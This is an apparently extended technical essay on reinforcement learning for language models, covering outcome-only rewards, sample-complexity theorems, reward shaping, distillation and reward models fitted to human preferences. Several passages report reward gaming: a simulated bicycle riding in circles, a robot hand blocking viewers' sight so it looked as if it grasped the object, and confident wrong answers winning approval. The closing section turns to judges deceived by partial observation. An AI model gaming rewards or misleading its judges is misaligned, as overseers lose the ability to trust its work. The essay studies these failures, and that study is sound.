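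One explanation is that every bit from reinforcement learning is about the task being graded, such as whether a bug was fixed. Predicting a token in the middle of a bug report has little to do with fixing the bug, so most of what a model learns from that token is noise for making repairs. Practitioners find that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts generally works less well than policy gradients, even though imitation provides a signal at every token. This supports the explanation, because imitation should do much better if bits per token decided the result. The comparison isn't clean, though, because reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, which imitation discards.

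A complementary explanation is that a good base model needs only a small correction. Researchers at Meta's FAIR laboratory took Schulman's experiment further with *TinyLoRA*, a method that can shrink the add-on to a single adjustable number. With 13 adjustable numbers and GRPO, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Even at 32 bits each, 13 numbers hold only 416 bits, so the model must already have learned nearly all the mathematics it needed. Schulman's team had avoided Qwen models in its main experiment because their pretraining data included material that improves their mathematics.

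This would also explain why reinforcement learning was so slow in video games. A game-playing network that starts from random settings has to learn everything from the score, including how to interpret the screen, and may need millions of attempts. A language model gets its general knowledge from pretraining and only has to learn which parts of it to use. On this account, reinforcement learning can quickly teach a fluent model to check its answers, but could never teach a model a language from scratch.

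In Ord's own explanation, reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks a developer trains it on, but Ord expects it to produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared as pretraining grew. Outsiders can't easily test this prediction because they would need to know which tasks the developers had trained on.

### Forecasts of poor scaling

Low efficiency matters less if developers can train for much longer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate the gains from longer training. For o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, using 100 times more computing for reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%. Letting the finished model use 100 times more computing to answer the questions raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Achieving the larger gain through training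 would take 10,000 times more computing. Data from OpenAI's next model, o3, fit the same pattern.

The early gains from reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training because developers had been spending so little on it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total bill by about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. Ord expected "another jump or two" in reasoning beyond GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in late 2025, after which scaling would no longer be cheap. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a million times more computing on reinforcement learning.

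Low information per score can explain only part of this pattern. If it multiplied the computing needed by a constant factor, however large, it would delay progress without changing the gain from each further tenfold increase in computing. But the factor grows if answers get longer during training, as they did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. When length rises in proportion to the number of attempts so far, 100 times as much computing produces only 10 times as many attempts. Developers could limit this effect by controlling the length of answers.

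Progress has not slowed since Ord made the forecast. In 2025, o3 succeeded half the time on research-engineering tasks that take people about an hour and a half, and the length of task models could manage was doubling every seven months. At that rate, they would have reached a full working day in autumn 2026. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the trend has roughly held, which counts against an early plateau. It is weaker evidence about Ord's exchange rate between training and answering, which assumes fixed methods, because better algorithms and better training tasks can also raise performance. Developers rarely publish how much computing each of these takes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the past year's progress came from longer training.

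### Why the starting model matters

A model that never succeeds gets no information from its scores, so the success rate of the base model determines whether training can begin at all. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, turned this into a theorem. For prompts on which the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, a version of the policy-gradient method can reduce the error rate to ε with a number of scored attempts of about

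$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here γ measures how clearly the model's internal features separate correct tokens from incorrect ones, and it has nothing to do with the discount factor. The term 1/α is the average number of attempts before the base model's first success. It is 22 for the repair agent at 95% reliability per decision and 556 at 90%. For a model that guesses blindly between just two options at each of 60 decisions, it is about 10¹⁸.

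Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the growth from 22 to 10¹⁸ the base model barrier. In the worst case, no algorithm that uses only final scores can avoid it. In their small simulation, the success rate on prompts that the base model had almost no chance of answering stayed at zero throughout training on final scores, but training on scores for each token removed the problem.

The theorem covers a simplified model in which only the last layer learns and every prompt has exactly one correct answer. A faulty program usually has many acceptable fixes, and the agent needs to find only one. Real models may also apply what they learn on easy prompts to hard ones, which a worst-case result doesn't rule out. The practical advice is still sound, and many developers already follow it by training the base model on examples that resemble the target tasks before reinforcement learning. This stage, known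 as mid-training, is meant to make the model succeed often enough to learn from its scores.

### Does training add abilities or only sharpen existing ones?

If a model can learn only from successes it already produces, reinforcement learning might do no more than make those successes common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with success rate p on a problem has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of solving it at least once in k attempts. The repair agent that succeeds 0.18% of the time would have a 37% chance of solving its problem at least once in 256 attempts.

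With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than their base models, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them across the mathematics benchmarks. On Minerva, one of these benchmarks, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They concluded that training made good solutions more likely but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Cai and colleagues found much the same in 2026. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by 0.5 percentage points on average.

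Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, defend the opposite view by multiplying the success rates of individual steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem 0.24% of the time. If training raises the rate per step to 70%, the model solves the problem 17% of the time. To test this, they invented algebraic systems that could not have appeared in pretraining data, trained models only on single operations, and tested them on chains of two to five. After training, the models could solve chains that they had failed in every one of many earlier attempts, and success on a chain closely followed the product of the success rates on its steps. Some individual skills got worse, because training maximises the average score and can improve one kind of problem at the expense of another.

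The two sides disagree partly about what counts as an ability. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model when it fails all 128 attempts. A model with a 0.24% success rate would do that 73% of the time, but it would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts 92% of the time. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts in some tests, and by that standard the model already had the ability. For someone who wants a program repaired, the difference between 0.24% and 17% matters more than whether the ability counts as new. Reliability matters even more on long tasks, where raising it from 90% to 95% per decision makes the repair agent succeed 26 times as often.

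Zhang and colleagues examined where training changes a model's answers. They had a base model with 4 billion parameters write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but replaced its next token whenever the trained version preferred a different one. Replacing about 4% of tokens raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, produced 35% of the gain by itself.

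These results support the idea that training makes a small correction, but it seems to do more than sharpen the base model, that is, make it favour its own most probable solutions. When Zhang and colleagues tried sharpening alone, it brought no improvement on the AIME problems, though this may be partly because their sampling method left more answers unfinished or stuck in repetition. On an easier set of problems, sharpening raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained model reached 84.4%. The trained model also solved 40% of the AIME problems when given 16 attempts at each, compared with 30% for its base model. The evidence therefore favours the view that training teaches a model to make a few important choices it would seldom make by itself, but mostly doesn't enable it to solve problems that the base model couldn't solve at all.

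### Starting near the goal

A developer who has one correct solution can make success common by starting the model near the end of it. An agent that gets each decision right 90% of the time and takes over a correct repair at decision 51 has ten decisions left and succeeds 35% of the time, compared with 0.18% from the beginning. Once it has mastered those ten, it can start at decision 41, and so on back to the bug report. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, explain that learning time then grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially.

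The simple version of the method was only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Performance dropped sharply each time the starting point moved back, possibly because the model had adapted too closely to the short problems. Mixing all the starting points throughout training fixed this, and the mixed version beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 4.1 points across eight reasoning tasks. The method needs correct solutions to start from, and for agents it also needs an environment that can restore a state from the middle of a task.

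Hindsight relabelling needs no solutions, because it turns every failure into an example of how to achieve something else. If a robot arm is supposed to push a block to one spot and pushes it to another, the trainer records the attempt as a success at reaching the second spot. This works well when goals are positions, because any end state is a possible goal and a program can tell which one the robot reached. It is much harder to apply to judged outcomes. Someone would have to work out what task a failed repair did accomplish, and that task may be one nobody would request.

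### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Another remedy is to give small rewards for progress along the way, which researchers call *shaping*. However, the model may learn to collect the small rewards without reaching the goal. In a well-known case, an agent riding a simulated bicycle received a reward for moving towards its destination and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

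Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The developer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every situation a number, such as the share of tests that currently pass. The bonus for moving from situation s to situation s′ must then be

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, the bonuses around any loop add up to zero. An agent that breaks a test and then repairs it loses exactly what it gains. Course slides from Brown University (2024) present this cancelling of loops as the intuition behind the theorem. If the potential is also zero once the episode is over, the bonuses in a complete attempt add up to −Φ of the starting situation, whatever the agent did, so the best policy stays the best.

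The condition is also necessary, because a developer who knows nothing more about the task can't be sure that any other kind of added reward will leave the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues traced several known failures of shaping to bonuses that did not meet the condition.

The guarantee leaves the goal unchanged but doesn't ensure faster learning. Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for several common algorithms, potential-based bonuses have the same effect as setting the learner's initial estimates of value, so they help only as much as the developer's guess about progress is accurate. They don't help algorithms such as GRPO, which add up the rewards in each attempt and compare the totals across attempts at the same problem. The bonuses shift every total by the same amount, and the shift disappears when GRPO subtracts the average. Engineers often give up the guarantee for stronger guidance.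 *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used direct bonuses that don't meet the condition for the guarantee.

### Learning from a teacher model

A stronger model can provide the missing information. In *distillation*, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's solutions token by token. Yue and colleagues found that distilled models, unlike those trained by reinforcement learning, solved problems that their base models failed even after many attempts. In a newer version, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher rates every token, so a long answer yields thousands of pieces of feedback instead of one. Reported speed-ups over training on outcome rewards range from 50 to 100 times.

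Cai and colleagues note that full distillation requires many worked solutions, depends on the teacher's quality, and may make the student forget other skills. They therefore use a teacher sparingly. Their method samples up to 256 attempts per problem, three times over, to find the limit of what the model can solve. A teacher then writes solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and the model trains on those solutions before training with ordinary GRPO. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models.

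That gain shows that the limit can move, but the new ideas came from the teacher, so it isn't evidence that reinforcement learning moved the limit. Searching for the limit also takes a lot of computation, with up to 768 attempts per problem. And a company training the strongest model in the world has no stronger teacher to use, except in areas where an older or more specialised model still does better.

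### The cost of waiting for the score

Even a model that succeeds half the time learns slowly if each attempt takes hours. A model generating 50 tokens a second needs 10 seconds for a 500-token chat answer, 40 minutes for the repair agent's 120,000 tokens, and more than five and a half hours for a million-token task. Running programs and tests takes additional time. Developers run many attempts in parallel, but if they update the model only when the whole batch finishes, the slowest attempt delays the update.

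The alternative is to keep updating the model while long attempts are still running. By the time an attempt is scored, the model has changed since the early decisions were made, so the score applies to an older policy. Algorithms correct for this by multiplying each update by the ratio of the new model's probability for an action to the old model's. For a whole attempt, the exact ratio is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each of 120,000 tokens has shifted at random by about 1%, that product typically differs from 1 by a factor of around 30 in either direction, so a few attempts can dominate an update.

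Most training systems therefore correct each token separately and cap the ratios. This keeps the updates stable but makes them slightly wrong on average. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's analysis, allowing ratios of up to 2 quadruples the number of updates their guarantee requires. Game-playing programs could learn from old attempts for a long time without much harm, but language models are much more easily harmed. Even small numerical differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them can make a training run collapse.

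More processors allow more attempts at once, but they can't shorten an attempt whose steps depend on one another. Some outcomes take even longer to judge. If the real test of a repair is whether the program keeps working for a month, the model that made the repair will be many versions out of date by the time the result is known.

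## Is one final judgement provably harder to learn from than a reward at every step?

Slow learning can come from the training algorithm or from the feedback itself. To separate the two causes, theorists work out how many attempts even the best algorithm would need with one score per episode, and how many with a reward at every step. Depending on the assumptions, the difference ranges from a modest factor to an enormous one.

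A combination lock with ten binary digits shows both extremes. It has 1,024 combinations. If the lock marks each digit right or wrong, the first attempt reveals the whole combination, so the second succeeds. If the lock only opens or stays shut, each failure rules out one combination, so opening it takes about 512 attempts on average.

Now suppose the lock shows only the number of correct digits. Each attempt still gets a single score, but changing one digit at a time reveals whether each digit was right, so 11 attempts are always enough. With 60 digits, a lock that marks each digit still takes 2 attempts to open, one that shows the count takes at most 61, and one that shows only whether it opened takes about 6 × 10¹⁷. The difficulty therefore comes from a score that stays at zero until every digit is right, not from having a single score per attempt.

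### What the theorems measure

A sample-complexity theorem bounds the number of episodes a learner needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose average score is within ε of the best. An upper bound means a particular algorithm needs at most that many episodes on every problem in some class. A lower bound means every algorithm needs at least that many on some problem in the class. Both usually omit constant and logarithmic factors, so they describe how the number grows but don't predict the length of a real training run.

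Most of these theorems assume good *coverage*, which means that the data include the situations a good policy would reach. A common measure is

$$C=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{\mu}_h(s,a)}$$

The numerator is the share of a good policy's attempts that take action a in situation s at step h, and the denominator is the share of attempts in the data that do so. If a good repair policy opens the right file at step 5 in half its attempts, and 5% of attempts in the data do the same, the ratio is 10. C is the largest such ratio, so a small C means good coverage.

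Coverage of whole attempts is much harder to achieve, because it depends on the ratio between the probabilities of complete sequences of actions. Suppose someone generates the data by flipping a coin to set each digit of the lock. Each correct digit appears in half the attempts, so C is 2. But the full correct combination appears in only one attempt in 1,024, so the ratio for whole attempts is 1,024.

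### When a final score is nearly as good

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study *offline* learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of attempts and can't make new ones. They prove that coverage of individual steps is enough to learn from final scores when the final score is a sum of hidden rewards for the steps. Researchers had generally expected this to require coverage of whole attempts.

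Their method splits the data in half and uses one half to fit a reward for each step, choosing rewards that add up as closely as possible to the observed totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards in the other half and runs an ordinary algorithm on the result. If the candidate reward functions include the true one, the error from the missing rewards falls below ε with about C·H³/ε² attempts, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidates.

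When rewards are fitted to totals, an error of +0.3 at one step can cancel an error of −0.3 at another, which is a problem if a new policy takes one step without the other. Jia and colleagues prove that this does little harm if the future depends only on the current situation and not on the route to it. Suppose attempts reach the same situation by two routes, and the fitted rewards are 0.3 too high for one route and correct for the other. The later steps are the same after either route, so no error in them can make both totals right. Some fitted totals then won't match the data, and the fitting procedure would reject those rewards. The only errors that remain are those that cancel on every common route, and they also cancel for a new policy that passes through the same situations.

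Jia and colleagues conclude that final scores are statistically no harder to learn from than step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the horizon H. They suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. But a polynomial factor can still be large, since H³ is 216,000 for the repair agent's 60 decisions.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies *online* learning, in which the learner makes its own attempts. Its algorithm finds the most optimistic combination of step rewards and value estimates that still fits the scores so far, and acts on it. If that combination is too optimistic, the new scores provide evidence against it. The algorithm needs about C·H³/ε² episodes, where C is now the coverage that the best possible dataset could provide for every policy under consideration. With step rewards, a comparable guarantee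 requires fewer episodes by a factor of about H.

The guarantee assumes that the developer's candidate functions can represent the true rewards and values, and every intermediate estimate the algorithm computes. The number of episodes also grows with the complexity of those functions. Even without that factor, the formula taken literally gives 216 million episodes for a single environment with 60 steps, C = 10 and ε = 0.1. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about 5.3 million scored attempts in its entire training run, so the worst-case guarantee is a poor forecast of how many episodes training takes in practice.

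Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much extra data a single score requires. They return to offline data and scores that are sums, but let each of the H steps contribute up to one point, so totals run from 0 to H. With good coverage, about H⁴/ε² attempts are both sufficient and necessary to get within ε of the best score. Earlier work proved that step rewards require at least H³/ε². If algorithms can reach that minimum, losing the step rewards multiplies the attempts needed by H. On a 60-step task, getting within 6 points of the best score would then take about 360,000 attempts instead of 6,000, ignoring constants.

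Their hardest problem is a fixed chain with one situation per step and two possible actions. The learner has nothing to explore and no uncertainty about what follows an action, so the extra factor comes entirely from compressing H rewards into one number.

### When a final score takes exponentially many attempts

Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step problem in which final scores are almost useless. The learner first tries to pick the one right direction in a d-dimensional space. The first step's reward rises as the choice gets closer to that direction, and the second step's reward falls by the same amount. A learner that sees both rewards can use either one to find the right direction in about d²/ε² episodes.

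The average total is 2/3 for every direction except the right one, where it is 7/9. A learner that sees only totals therefore can't tell whether it is getting closer. With d = 100, the construction allows more than 600 million directions, and the learner has to try a fixed share of them. The difficulty comes from the number of possible actions, not the length of the task. This result is consistent with the guarantee of C·H³/ε² episodes, because no single dataset can cover so many actions well, and C is therefore exponentially large.

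Ren and Xie's analysis matters more for long tasks. It covers tasks that succeed only if every step is right, where the learner sees only whether the whole attempt succeeded. They prove that any offline learner may need a number of attempts that grows like 2ᴴ, where H is the number of steps, even when the data cover every individual step well. Bringing the average shortfall below 1/8 may take more than 2ᴴ⁻² attempts, which is 256 for ten steps and about 3 × 10¹⁷ for 60.

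This doesn't contradict the result of Jia and colleagues, because the lock fails one of that result's assumptions under either of two descriptions of a situation. If a situation consists only of the position of the next digit, coverage is good (C = 2), but the score is not a sum of step rewards. If a situation also includes the digits already entered, the score is such a sum, with 0 for each of the first nine digits and 1 for a tenth digit that completes the combination. But only one attempt in 1,024 in the data contains that final step, so coverage is poor (C = 1,024).

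Many real scores lie between a sum and a lock. Ren and Xie prove that learning is still feasible for some of these, as long as differences in the step rewards show up in the final score. Scoring a repair by the share of tests it passes can help in this way if a partly correct repair passes some of them.

Turning outcomes into step rewards doesn't avoid the problem, because the step rewards still have to be estimated from outcomes. Jia and colleagues analyse a method that runs continuations from the middle of an attempt, as VinePPO does, and rewards each action by its estimated advantage, which is the success rate after the action minus the success rate before it. For a new policy, these advantages add up on average to its improvement over the old policy, so they don't change which policy is best. Rewarding each action by the success rate after it alone can favour a worse policy. In the lock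 example, a policy that guesses digits by coin flip has a 1 in 512 chance of opening the lock after a correct first digit and no chance after a wrong one, so it takes hundreds of continuations to tell the two apart.

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) finds that exponential growth can also arise because later steps blur the difference between good and bad earlier steps. If each step preserves a fraction η of the information, only ηᵏ of the signal about a decision remains k steps later, and the number of attempts needed to evaluate that decision grows like 1/ηᵏ. In an example of a 50-stage factory with η = 0.85, final tests on 10,000 products can reveal the quality of work up to about 47 stages back. Testing ten times as many products would add only about 14 stages.

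This could explain why PPO's value network ranked early actions almost at random in the household and shopping tests. Emadi argues that near-constant predictions for early steps may be the best a value network can make from the data. However, if the final score hardly depends on an early step, a mistake there hardly lowers the score. The loss of signal matters more when many small effects add up, or when people need the early step to be right for its own sake.

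### When the judge only compares two attempts

Many judges don't give scores and only pick the better of two attempts. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that learning from comparisons need not take any extra episodes. Their method works as an intermediary between the judge and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

1. It keeps a set of reward functions that fit the comparisons made so far.
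2. When the algorithm needs a score for an attempt and the functions roughly agree, the method returns that score without consulting the judge.
3. If the functions disagree, the judge compares the attempt several times with a fixed reference attempt, and the method discards functions that don't fit the answers.

The number of comparisons depends mainly on how complex the reward function is and how accurate the scores need to be. It doesn't grow with the number of episodes, which matters when a person makes the comparisons.

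The guarantee requires a known rule for how the difference in quality between two attempts affects the chance that the judge prefers the better one, and that chance must change noticeably as the difference grows. A judge who always picks the better attempt, however small the margin, can make the best policy impossible to identify. Suppose one policy always produces a decent repair, while another produces an excellent repair half the time and a poor one otherwise. This judge's choices show that excellent beats decent and decent beats poor, but not whether the excellent repairs are good enough to justify the risk of poor ones. A judge who sometimes picks the worse repair provides more information, because the frequency of those choices shows how large each gap in quality is.

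Large score gaps are hard to measure even with a suitably inconsistent judge. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the better attempt wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the difference in score. It wins 73% of the time when Δ is 1 and 99.995% of the time when Δ is 10. With a gap of 10, the weaker attempt wins about once in 22,000 comparisons on average, so the results are almost no help in telling a gap of 10 from a gap of 12.

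*Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) gives the corresponding constant in its bounds as 2 + e^H + e^(−H) when each of the H steps can add one point. For H = 60, this is about 10²⁶. If the total always lies between 0 and 1, the constant is about 5.

Chen and colleagues, and Ren and Xie, each extend their algorithms from scores to comparisons and find the same main dependence on the horizon. Both results leave out constants that depend on the comparison model. Comparisons are therefore a good substitute for scores when the attempts are of similar quality, but the theorems give much weaker guarantees when total scores can differ widely.

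### Why fitting the reward first can fail

To train a policy from comparisons, developers usually fit a reward model first and then train the policy on it. Chen and colleagues show that separating these stages can leave a learner stuck forever, even if it keeps collecting scores and refitting the model. In their example, the learner's first action makes no difference, and its second is a choice between A and B.

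| | First step | Second step, A | Second step, B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Mistaken rewards | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

A is better by 0.01. But while the learner has tried only B, the true rewards and the mistaken ones both fit the observed total of 0.39. If the fitting procedure picks the mistaken rewards, B looks better and the learner chooses it again. The new score also fits both sets, so the learner never tries A and keeps scoring 0.01 less than A would, however many episodes it runs.

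Chen and colleagues avoid this trap by choosing the rewards and the policy together. Under the true rewards, A earns 0.40, more than B can earn, so their algorithm eventually tries A. The observed total of 0.40 then rules out the mistaken rewards.

The example is a worst case. It uses one particular algorithm and assumes the fitting procedure always breaks the tie in favour of the mistaken rewards. A language model picks its actions at random, so it might try A by chance. But in the usual two-stage pipeline, trying A may not help, because a reward model that gets no new judgements during training will score A at 0.38 and the policy will learn to avoid it. Wu and Sun point out that practitioners often neglect whether the reward model is accurate, whether PPO explores enough, and how to collect more feedback as training proceeds.

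Wang and colleagues add that, without good existing data, fitting a complete reward function before training the policy requires exploration at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. Jia and colleagues also fit the rewards first, but their basic guarantee assumes that the data cover everything any candidate policy might do. The two-stage approach is therefore safe only to the extent that the judgements cover the situations the trained policy will reach.

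### How far the theorems reach language models

Good step coverage is hard for a language model because its situation is the whole text so far, so two attempts that differ in one early word never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage at the token level then amounts to coverage of whole attempts. If training makes every token of a particular answer 1% more likely, the ratio for a 500-token answer is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. For a 120,000-token repair, the ratio has more than 500 digits. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, since many texts amount to the same repair, but they show why a theorem based on step coverage offers little assurance for long tasks.

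A strong base model helps because it doesn't choose the digits at random. The repair agent that gets each decision right 95% of the time already succeeds in 4.6% of its attempts, so the lock is a poor model of its task. The lock is a much better model of a task on which the agent never succeeds. For a model that only guesses at 60 two-way choices, the base model barrier of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu is about 10¹⁸ scored attempts. A judge that checks the answer after every choice reduces this to 60 × 2, or 120, ignoring other factors.

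Even a perfect reward model doesn't remove that barrier if it scores only complete answers. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on the MATH500 problems. Training raised the chance of a correct answer on many problems, but for the hardest ones the estimated chance was zero before and after training. This fits the theory, although a very small chance can also produce an estimate of zero.

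Theory and practice also differ in the algorithms they use. The upper bounds of Jia, Chen, Ren and their colleagues apply to methods that search through whole classes of reward and value functions. Chen and colleagues describe the central calculation in their main algorithm as inefficient, though they offer a simpler algorithm for environments without randomness. Language-model developers use gradient descent with PPO or GRPO, which the upper bounds don't cover. The lower bounds do apply to gradient descent when it learns from the same kind of data, but only on the hardest problems in each class.

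How much step rewards help in practice has to be tested by experiment. In a controlled study of logical reasoning, *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), training on final answers alone made models worse at inferring explanations from observations (abductive reasoning) than they were before training. Giving step rewards a 20% weight reversed the decline.

The theorems also assume that scores are right on average or that comparisons follow a known rule, with at most small errors. They don't cover a judge that consistently prefers worse attempts, and collecting more of its judgements would not correct that error.

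## How is a judgement turned into a reward, and what is lost?

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for every attempt, but people are not good at giving scores. Casper and colleagues note that human ratings are poorly calibrated, differ between raters and depend on the order in which the examples appear. Choosing the better of two answers takes less effort, so developers usually train reward models on these choices. The trained model can then score millions of attempts that people don't have time to read.

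### From choices to scores

A rater usually sees a prompt with two answers and marks a position on a scale, for example from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers commonly reduce this mark to a choice between A and B before training. Both answers can be wrong, since the winner only has to be better than the other. The answers should come from the model in training or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own tendencies. Developers therefore have to keep buying comparisons as the model changes. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 over six weeks as a small one.

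The standard method for turning choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a positive strength, and an answer of strength pᵢ beats one of strength pⱼ with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). An answer of strength 3 therefore beats one of strength 1 three times out of four. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on training language models, replaces each strength with its logarithm, r = log p, because a neural network can output any number, including a negative one. The result is the formula from the previous section:

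$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives three repairs scores of 2, 1 and 0. Each point of difference multiplies the odds of being preferred by about 2.7, so a gap of 2 means odds of 7.4 to 1. The model therefore predicts that raters will prefer the best repair to the middle one 73% of the time, the middle one to the worst 73% of the time, and the best to the worst 88% of the time. The third rate follows from the other two. If raters preferred the best repair to the worst only 75% of the time, no set of scores could reproduce all three rates, and the reward model could only approximate them.

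The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score at the end of the answer. For each pair, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If the model scores the first repair 1 point above the second, the loss is 0.31 when a rater picks the first and 1.31 when a rater picks the second. Picking the first pushes the gap wider with a strength of 0.27, and picking the second pushes it narrower with a strength of 0.73. When 73 raters in 100 pick the first repair, these pushes balance and the gap stays at 1.

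The gap therefore measures how consistently raters prefer an answer, not necessarily how much better it is. If every rater prefers one repair because of a trivial difference in wording, the pushes never balance and the gap keeps growing as long as training continues. Casper and colleagues give an example of the opposite error. Raters always value one kind of answer at 1. They value a second kind at 10 when they notice its merits, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. The first kind wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score, even though raters value the second kind at 4 on average.

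Meta tried to use the strength of preferences in Llama 2 by requiring larger score gaps for strongly preferred answers. It dropped this for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank at scale.

### What choices cannot determine

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition that adding any constant to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt doesn't change the choices it predicts. So if a repair of one bug scores 3 and a repair of a different bug scores 1, the scores are no evidence that the first repair is better, or that either of them works.

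Arbitrary shifts in a prompt's scores don't affect GRPO, because it subtracts the average score of attempts at the same prompt. With a method that uses one baseline for all prompts, such shifts would reward every attempt at one prompt and penalise every attempt at another. The lack of a fixed zero point also matters to a developer who wants to discard all answers below some fixed score.

The scale of the score can also depend on how careful the raters are. If careful raters choose the better repair 88% of the time and hurried raters choose it 73% of the time, the same difference in quality becomes a score gap of 2 in the careful raters' dataset and 1 in the hurried raters' dataset.

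These gaps would do little harm if the raters saw everything and followed the formula. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier theorem that unlimited comparisons would then determine the total score of every episode up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best policy. The comparisons would not determine how to divide that total among the episode's steps, so a reward model trained on whole episodes doesn't solve credit assignment.

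Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, which an ordinary classifier can also do. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several answers, but not to make the earlier choice between reliably decent repairs and occasionally excellent ones.

Choices also leave out the rater's reasons. Suppose the winning repair fixes the bug, is shorter and has clearer comments, while the losing one leaves the bug in place. The dataset records only which repair won, so a reward model that scores only brevity would predict this choice correctly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) calls this omission a fundamental flaw in the design of today's preference data. More varied pairs help because they include short repairs that fail, but they can't separate all the features that tend to occur together.

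Disagreement between people disappears in a similar way. If 70% of raters always prefer concise answers and 30% always prefer detailed ones, the combined choices look the same as if each rater chose concise answers 70% of the time. The reward model learns a reward gap of 0.85 in both cases, and training on it favours concise answers for everyone. A developer who records which rater made each choice can at least detect the two groups.

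### How reliable human raters are

In three early projects at OpenAI and Anthropic, raters agreed with each other or with researchers 63% to 77% of the time, according to figures collected by Casper and colleagues. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on a sample of 300 prompts, after excluding some cases. Random choices between two answers would agree half the time.

People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If people choose their favourite answer in each comparison with the same fixed probability, that probability is 80%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a perfect reward model would then predict only 80% of the choices. When the original preference was slight, people repeated it in 17 of 29 cases, which is not distinguishable from coin flips.

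More data averages out this kind of noise, but it doesn't remove errors that most raters share. For example, Lambert notes that raters tend to favour long answers, certain formatting, a good opening and agreement with their own views. Casper and colleagues add that confident wrong answers can win approval, and that raters paid by the item have a reason to cut corners. Even with unlimited time, evaluators in one experiment they describe missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

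A reward model trained on raters' choices learns their preference for length or confidence along with their preference for correctness, since both help it predict what they pick. The next section covers how a policy exploits these preferences.

### When the judge sees only part of the work

In another of Casper and colleagues' examples, developers used the judgements of people watching a flat image to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object, because they couldn't tell this from reaching it. Someone who judges a software agent by its log or final report has a similarly limited view.

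Lang and colleagues analyse this situation mathematically. A judge sees part of an episode, forms a belief about the rest, and estimates its score. Write J for a policy's true average score and J_obs for its average score as the judge estimates it. The difference comes from the judge's average overestimate, E⁺, and average underestimate, E⁻:

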